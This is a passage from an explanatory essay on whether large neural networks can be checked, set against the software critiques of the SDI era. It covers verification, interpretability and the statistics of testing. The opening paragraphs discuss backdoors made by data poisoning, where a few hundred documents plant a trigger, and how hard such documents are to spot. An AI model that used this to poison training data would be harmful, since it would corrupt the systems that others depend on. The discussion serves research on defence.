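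The larger model's data would therefore be harder to check. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest model's standard dataset has about 12 million documents and the largest's has about 260 million. Someone who reads 10,000 random documents from the smaller dataset has a 19 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 250, compared with 1 per cent for the larger dataset.

Larger datasets are also more likely to contain enough poison. Suppose one web document in a million carries the same poison. The smaller dataset would contain about 12 such documents, which is far too few, while the larger would contain about 260, which is enough. The critics' argument about size does hold here, but it applies to the size of the dataset. Parameter count matters only because developers usually train larger models on more data.

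Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, chosen because it is easy to detect, and a subtler one might need more examples. Current flagship models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for them. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Accidental errors are also unlikely to repeat the same trigger 250 times.

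### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Two models can have the same average error and fail in quite different ways. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4. So does a model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half, although its average answer is exactly right. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance, and they split the total as

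error = bias² + variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked language models each question at least 30 times to measure how much of their total error came from variance. They called this share "error-incoherence". The questions covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, programming tasks and attitudes to AI risk. Most of the models were closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. To study the effect of size, they used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and they described size as an imperfect proxy for intelligence.

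Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although the team described the latter trend as noisy. Errors can become less consistent even as total error falls, if variance shrinks proportionally less than bias². For example, if bias² drops from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, but variance's share of it rises from 40 to 67 per cent.

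The team found a stronger link with the length of a model's reasoning. Longer attempts at the same question were much less consistent than shorter ones, although they were about as accurate. In a simplified experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, as if they had learned where to go sooner than how to get there steadily.

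Inconsistent errors are easier to fix than the ones that worried SDI's critics. Having satellites vote does not help if they all run the same faulty program, because they all give the same wrong answer. Averaging several of a language model's answers does reduce the variance. When the team averaged *E* answers from o4-mini, the variance fell to about 1/*E* of its original level, but the bias did not change.

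Averaging several attempts helps only if a system can try again, and an agent that has deleted a file or fired an interceptor can't. The team's tasks also had clear right answers. The team expected bias to dominate if developers rewarded the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with the flipped sign in 2019, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more accurately.

### Counting steps instead of parameters

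The old formula for the chance of a perfect program, (1 − *q*)^*N*, might work better for an agent, a model that carries out a task in a series of steps, such as running commands. *N* would be the number of steps and *q* the chance that a step ruins the task. With *q* at 1 per cent, an agent would complete about 37 per cent of 100-step tasks. If the formula held, long tasks would be as hopeless for agents as Ralston thought perfect long programs were for programmers.

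Data from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, can be used to check this. METR gives models tasks, mostly in programming, and records how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR put this horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 27 minutes at 80 per cent success.

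If the model failed at a constant rate *k* per minute of task length, its chance of success on a task of *t* minutes would be e^(−*kt*). Setting this to one half at 289 minutes gives *k* = 0.0024. The chance of success would then be 80 per cent at ln(1.25)/0.0024, or about 93 minutes, which is more than three times the measured 80 per cent horizon.

A constant failure rate that gives 80 per cent success on 27-minute tasks implies only 9 per cent success on 289-minute tasks, where METR estimated 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore failed more often on short tasks, and less often on long ones, than a constant rate predicts.

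One explanation is that tasks differ in kind as well as length. If the model always failed on 16 per cent of tasks, however short, and failed on the others at a constant rate of about 10 per cent an hour, its results would match both of METR's figures. Two adjustable numbers can be made to fit two measurements, so the match doesn't prove the explanation, but it shows that a small share of impossible tasks could produce the gap. Agents can also notice and undo their mistakes, which the programs in the old argument could not do.

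The measurements are uncertain too. METR estimates both horizons from a smooth curve fitted to its results, and its 95 per cent range for the longer one is 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. At the bottom of that range, a constant failure rate would predict an 80 per cent horizon of about 35 minutes, close to METR's estimate of 27 minutes.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It then estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 320 minutes. If the failure rate were constant, the model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 103 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

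In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that month, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling about every four months. None of this can be plotted against parameters, because Anthropic doesn't publish its models' sizes.

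### Size in European law

The critics of SDI saw a program's size as a sign of hidden mistakes, while European lawmakers have used a model's size as a sign of its ability, and therefore of how much it could affect the public. Under Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act, a model with "at least a billion of parameters" counts as general enough for a wide range of tasks if it was trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision, which includes learning to predict the next word of ordinary text. Annex XIII lists the number of parameters among the criteria for deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, along with its data, training computation, test results and number of users.

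In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission turned to training computation. Its *General FAQ* explains that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, images or video. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes computation as a combined measure of parameters and data, which fits the formula 6*ND*.

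The Commission considers 10²³ operations typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, and the guidelines of the European Commission (2025) include an annex on models of about that size. But by the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ operations, nearly three times as many tokens as Olmo 3 had. Llama 2 7B has seven times the recital's number of parameters, but its 8.4 × 10²² operations are below the threshold. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model would need about 29 billion parameters to reach it.

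The Commission allows exceptions to the threshold, since a model above it may be too specialised to count as general-purpose and a model below it may still be general enough. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable and poses a systemic risk, but the developer can try to persuade the Commission otherwise.

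## Can a network be checked where a large program could not?

Regulators can use parameter counts and training computation to decide which networks deserve attention, but engineers can't use them to predict whether a particular network will fail. Parnas thought engineers found other products easier to check than software because those products responded smoothly to small changes, were made of many copies of a few small parts, or had few enough states that engineers could test them all.

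### Parnas's criteria applied to a network

A ReLU network meets the criterion of continuity because it only multiplies, adds and replaces negative values with zero, and none of these operations makes the output jump. But even a small network can have a very steep slope. For example, a layer with two units can compute 2·max(0, *x*) − 4·max(0, *x* − 0.5), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as *x* goes from 0 to 1. With ten such layers in sequence, the output rises and falls 512 times over the same range, and moving *x* from 0 to 0.001 takes it from 0 to nearly 1. This network has only 61 parameters.

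Small changes can still cause abrupt jumps whenever the system has to make a choice. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a program then picks one token. If "keep" scores 5.000 and "delete" scores 5.001, a tiny change in the scores can reverse the choice. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so one reversal can change the rest of the answer. An image classifier has the same problem at the boundary between two labels, and so does a conventional program that fires at anything faster than 6 kilometres a second when an object is moving at about that speed.

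Networks only partly meet the criterion of repetition. Llama-7B has 32 layers of the same design, and one piece of code runs them all. Engineers can test that code thoroughly, as they test the design of one memory cell. But every layer has its own weights, so engineers can't infer how layer 6 behaves from how layer 5 does. Checking a sample of weights isn't enough either, because the sample could miss a single "super weight" that matters more than thousands of others.

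A language model has far too many possible states to check them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A computer that had tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

A ten-line program that counts the commas in the same prompt also has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs, yet a programmer can be sure it works after reading it once. It treats every token in one of two ways, so there are only two cases to consider. The number of inputs rules out exhaustive testing of either the program or the network, but the difficulty of checking by reasoning depends on how many cases someone has to consider separately.

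### How many pieces a network has

Parnas thought that engineers could often verify hybrid systems, which combine continuous parts with a few switches. They list the combinations of switch positions and use ordinary mathematics within each. A ReLU network also combines continuous parts with switches, since each unit either passes its input along or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network computes a single linear function, so it divides the possible inputs into regions with one linear function in each. Parnas's method works if there are few regions.

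A network with *N* units has 2^*N* combinations of on and off, but most never occur. In a network with two inputs, three units in the first layer define three lines, which divide the plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight combinations. In deeper networks the lines bend, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. The ten layers in the earlier example have only 20 units but produce 1,024 pieces.

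Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that such cases are unusual. They proved that the average number of regions in a network with random weights is limited to roughly

*N*^*d* / *d*!

where *d* is the number of inputs and *N* is much larger than *d*. Depth does not appear in the formula. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019), they had proved that the average number of regions along a straight line grows only in proportion to the number of units.

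"Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns" (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) reports counts of activation regions, the sets of inputs that switch on the same units, during training on handwritten digits. The counts were made on planes through the origin and two training images. A network with three layers of 20 units should start with about 60²/2 = 1,800 regions on such a plane, compared with 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, on/off combinations of its units. The count dipped slightly and recovered during training, but never grew exponentially. Even networks that had to memorise random data did not use many more regions.

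The result suggests that trained networks are much simpler than the most complicated networks of the same size, but it doesn't make them easy to check. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a network with 10,000 units could have about 10¹²⁰⁰ regions in the full space of images. The proof assumes certain constants stay bounded, which nobody has proved for training, and the experiments used small networks. Language models multiply and exponentiate numbers in their attention layers, which decide how much each token draws on the others, so their functions are not made of linear pieces.

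The whole input space has far too many regions to check, but a small neighbourhood of one image may touch only a few. Much of the work on proving properties of networks is therefore limited to such neighbourhoods.

### What people can prove about programs

A proof can cover every input without trying any of them, which would avoid the problem of testing. In one of his 1985 essays, Parnas explained why proofs would not make the SDI software trustworthy. He wrote that researchers in the field would consider a 500-line program large, and that the programs whose proofs he had seen were well under that length and did simple mathematical tasks. He had seen no proof of a program such as a model of the Earth's gravity field, and only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure. That attempt made "extremely unrealistic assumptions".

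He also had two objections that did not depend on the program's length. A proof shows that a program matches its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification for a battle with an unknown enemy. Proofs can also contain mistakes, and he thought long ones read only by their authors were unreliable.

In 2009 a team in Australia led by Gerwin Klein announced a proof for seL4, a program far longer than any that Parnas had seen verified. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between other programs, with about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The team proved that the C code meets a formal specification for every input and sequence of events, which rules out crashes and several common security holes. Because a computer checked every step, the proof didn't depend on people carefully reading its roughly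 200,000 lines.

The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. It assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct, and it covered a kernel running on one processor. Later work checked the compiled machine code for some processors, so users no longer had to trust the compiler.

At a rate of 20 person-years for 8,700 lines, a proof for ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years. The 6,500 programmers needed to match the space shuttle's standard could do that in three and a half years. The estimate is probably much too low, because proof effort tends to grow faster than program length. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues found in 2015 that the length of a proof grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proved. SDI would still have lacked a specification, so a proof could have shown only that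 the software followed the programmers' guesses about Soviet decoys.

A training program such as nanoGPT, with 600 lines, is short enough to verify by proof. A proof might show that it calculates the gradients correctly and updates the weights as intended. It would not show how the trained network behaves, because that depends on the data.

### Why exact proofs about networks are hard

Researchers who verify networks usually prove statements about a range of inputs. A typical statement is that a classifier will give a photograph the same label even if someone changes every pixel slightly. If the network's units never switched between on and off within that range, this would be an ordinary problem in linear algebra. But each unit that might switch doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units create 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

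*Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for avoiding most of these cases. It adapts the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. The adapted algorithm allows a unit's input and output to be temporarily inconsistent and corrects them as it goes, as the later extension *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains. It splits a unit into its on and off cases only when it has to.

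Katz and colleagues tested the method on networks for ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 parameters, roughly ten times the size that earlier methods could analyse. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished.

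Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that was always fast would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. A test problem from the 2025 competition encodes one of these problems as a network. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses such as "*a* or not *b* or *c*" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies them all. With true as 1 and false as 0, a single unit can compute max(0, 1 − *a* − (1 − *b*) − *c*), which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more units per variable can detect values between 0 and 1. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses therefore becomes a network with 600 units, and deciding whether its output can reach a certain value also decides whether the formula can be satisfied.

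A formula with 100 true-or-false variables has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, though good solvers quickly settle most formulas of this size. NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and networks trained for practical use may be easier to check.

Modern tools save time by calculating bounds before splitting a problem into cases. Suppose a network computes *y* = max(0, *x* + 1) − max(0, *x*) for *x* between −1 and 1, and the goal is to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between −1 and 2. These bounds are too loose to prove the claim, so the tool considers negative and positive *x* separately. In the first case *y* equals *x* + 1, and in the second it equals exactly 1, so *y* never exceeds 1. The best tools do this on graphics processors, calculating bounds for the whole network and splitting cases only where the bounds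 are too loose.

### How large the verified networks are

Research teams compare their verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Eleven teams took part in the latest, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from 100 parameters to 138 million.

| Network | Parameters | What the tools had to decide |
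|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | whether a safety condition holds in every state, described by 2 to 6 numbers |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | whether the advice has certain properties over ranges of five inputs |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | whether a photograph keeps its label if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Image classifiers for 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | whether a photograph keeps its label after slight changes |
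| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | whether a photograph keeps its label after changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The organisers set these problems, and the tools did not solve all of them. Only the smallest networks had to meet a condition everywhere in their input space. For the classifiers, each problem concerned one photograph and its near neighbours, so a successful proof does not cover photographs outside that neighbourhood.

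Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a verification problem is. In the worst case, the computation needed doubles with every unit that might switch on or off. Larger networks usually have more such units, but a network with 138 million parameters may be easy to check if only one pixel can change, because few units can then switch. One set of problems in the competition came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to compute exactly the same function but be harder to verify.

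The vision transformers are the closest of these networks to a language model. Their designers had to make them shallow and narrow so that the tools had a chance of checking them, and the transformers labelled only about 60 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. Kimi K2 has about 13 million times as many parameters as the larger vision transformer.

Language also makes specifications harder to write, and no one has written inequalities that would define a harmful answer. In one set of problems, a small classifier with 4,000 parameters had to recognise sentences such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human. A much larger language model turned each sentence into 30 numbers, which were the classifier's input. The tools could check the classifier over a range of these numbers, but not whether the larger model had represented the sentence correctly.

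Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. For that reason, Kaulen and colleagues included test problems with known answers, and an incorrect answer loses a team 15 times as many points as a correct one earns. In 2025 they found that some counterexamples, inputs that a tool gave to show that a network could misbehave, worked on one type of computer but not on another because of rounding. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules in 2026, but acknowledged that a network's real, rounded arithmetic may differ from the exact arithmetic that many verification methods assume. The proof for seL4 has a similar gap because it assumes that the hardware works as described.

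### Shorter proofs from understanding

The comma counter is easy to check because its reader understands how it works. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, investigated whether understanding a network could also shorten proofs of its performance. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's method from its weights.

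Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has 8,320 parameters and got about 99.9 per cent of inputs right. They found that the networks give far more attention to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

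There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. Gross and colleagues compared that approach with 101 strategies that use some knowledge of the network's structure. The table gives three of the 102 strategies.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, or about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three parts and check each | 2²⁵, or about 34 million | 95.3% |
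| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹, or about 2 million | 70.2% |

The network's accuracy is the same in every row. The middle proof needs about four million times less computation than trying every input and guarantees an accuracy only five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by 25 points. The guarantees drop because the explanation is not perfectly accurate, and a proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

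These worst-case assumptions add up. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is usually within about 10 of zero. A proof that has no information about the signs must allow for a total as large as 100. One short proof by Gross and colleagues guaranteed 63 per cent accuracy, but only 0.0003 per cent when it used a cruder way of bounding the leftover errors. They expect errors of this kind to be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers, and suggest arguments about typical behaviour as a possible alternative to worst-case proofs.

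The computation these proofs need depends on the length of the list and the size of the vocabulary, as well as on the size of the network. Each extra number in the list multiplies the work of trying every input by at least 64. The middle proof's computation grows with the cube of the vocabulary and the square of the list's length. For 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 10¹⁹ operations, leaving out constants, far fewer than were used to train GPT-3. A computer could run such a proof, but only for a one-layer network whose task people already understand, and nobody has a comparable explanation of a large language model.

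*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for a different purpose, judging explanations of networks. If two explanations of the same network lead to proofs of equal length, the explanation whose proof guarantees more is more accurate. This comparison is useful to researchers even if no one ever proves anything about a commercial model.

### Networks that people can read

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make transformers themselves easier to understand by forcing most of their weights to be zero while training them on Python code. Only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest networks. Each unit therefore had few connections, which a person could trace.

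The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, and called what remained a circuit. Circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end of the text. When researchers deleted only this circuit, the network could no longer do the task.

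Understanding another circuit revealed a failure that tests with short lists would have missed. To close nested lists, the network needs a count of the opening brackets, which it estimates by averaging a signal for them over the text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the network would then close the list with too few brackets. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

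Weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, are the closest that networks have come to allowing the kind of inspection programmers carry out on source code. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that researchers can explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, unlike those of ordinary networks. In an ordinary network, one weight may contribute to many unrelated tasks, so it is hard to say what any one weight is for, let alone whether it is right.

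When Gao and colleagues gave a sparse network more parameters but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, it predicted code better and its circuits shrank, which made it easier to read. In Parnas's experience, by contrast, larger software was always more difficult to build.

Computation is the main obstacle. Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as ordinary networks of the same ability, so matching a model that cost $10 million to train could cost $1 billion to $10 billion. The team had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and said the method could not produce or fully explain the most capable models. A researcher needed about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely, and all three handled simple tasks. They also acknowledged that larger models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

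### A test that ignores size

A tester can also ignore the inside of a system and count its failures. Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or about e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if *n* trials produce no failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that

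*p* ≤ 3/*n*

The formula does not depend on the number of lines of code or parameters. It applies equally to a ten-line program, the SDI software and Kimi K2, if the trials are a fair sample of real use.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one of those trials fails, the tester can only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 630. Testing SDI this way would have required 3,000 realistic Soviet attacks. For a chatbot, 3,000 conversations are easy to collect, and one person could read them in a couple of weeks.

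A failure rate as low as one in a billion is much harder to demonstrate. Ladkin explains that aircraft certification rules call for evidence that the most critical devices fail dangerously no more than once in a billion hours. By the same formula, that takes 3 billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand devices at once would still take 340 years.

Two 1993 articles showed that better testing methods can't avoid this limit. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA used calculations like the one above. They also found that having several teams write separate versions of the software doesn't help, because nobody can test precisely enough whether the versions fail independently. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which calculate how evidence should change an existing opinion. As Ladkin summarises their result, a tester who wants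 to be confident of less than one failure in a million hours must have been about that confident before the tests.

Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that a system fails once in a million hours or once in a billion hours, and then runs it for 10,000 hours without a failure. A system with the lower failure rate would almost certainly pass this test, and even one with the higher rate would pass 99 per cent of the time. So the engineer's confidence in the lower rate rises only from 50 per cent to just over 50 per cent.

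An engineer who knows nothing about the failure rate might treat every rate as equally likely before testing. In that case, after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A thousand hours without a failure would give about a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only a 50 per cent chance of surviving another thousand.

Ladkin estimated that even the best testing finds only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, so it would miss the rarest third of the faults in Edward Adams's IBM data. He thought mathematical methods of development were valuable because they eliminate whole classes of errors. But he did not think any method could support claims of extremely low failure rates, and he recommended giving up such claims.

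Computation is not the main problem in running 3 billion trials of a large language model. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, it would need about 2 × 10²³ operations to write 3 billion answers of 1,000 tokens, a little over twice the computation used to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The computation per trial grows in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses, but the number of trials stays the same.

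Judging the answers is harder. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 5,700 years. Another model could judge them, but if it raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, people would have 300,000 false alarms to review. Developers would also have to repeat the check whenever they trained the model further, since training GPT-4o on only 6,000 examples of insecure code changed its answers on unrelated subjects.

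Most importantly, the trials have to resemble use. An attacker looks for prompts that ordinary users would never write, so a model that has answered 3 billion ordinary questions safely may still fail on the attacker's first prompt.

### Where size limits the checker

Size affects each method in a different way.

| Method | How the cost grows | Largest example | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|---|
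| Proof about a program | faster than the length of the program | 8,700 lines of C | every input, if the specification and other assumptions are right |
| Exact proof about a network | in the worst case, doubles with each unit that might switch | 138 million parameters attempted | usually inputs close to one example |
| Compact proof | grows with vocabulary and input length; leftover errors grow with depth | 8,320 parameters | average accuracy on a simple task |
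| Weight-sparse network | 100 to 1,000 times the computation of an ordinary network | tens of millions of nonzero weights | simple tasks that people have studied |
| Counting failures | in proportion to the parameters used in each trial | any size | average failure rate in similar use |

Size seriously limits any check that requires someone to follow what the parts do. No proof or explanation yet covers the general behaviour of a network with a billion parameters, and the critics of SDI were right that none would cover a program of ten million lines in their time. For both, the lack of a specification is as great an obstacle as size. Even tools a million times faster couldn't prove that a language model never gives harmful advice until someone had defined harmful advice precisely.

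Size hardly matters when people only need evidence that a system seldom fails in conditions they can reproduce. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 conversations, testers will find it within a few thousand trials, whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion. For a claim of one failure in a billion uses, or for a battle that nobody can rehearse, trials are not enough for a network of any size, and someone has to analyse the network itself. That is probably possible for a network of 61 parameters, which gives it an advantage over Kimi K2.

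Engineers can put a small program between a large network and whatever it controls. A few dozen lines of code could keep a valve closed above a certain pressure, whatever the network outputs. Engineers can easily prove that code this short enforces the limit, and the proof holds however many parameters the network has. This works for rules that someone can state in advance. A rule against firing at decoys would need a test for decoys, which is what the large network was there to provide.
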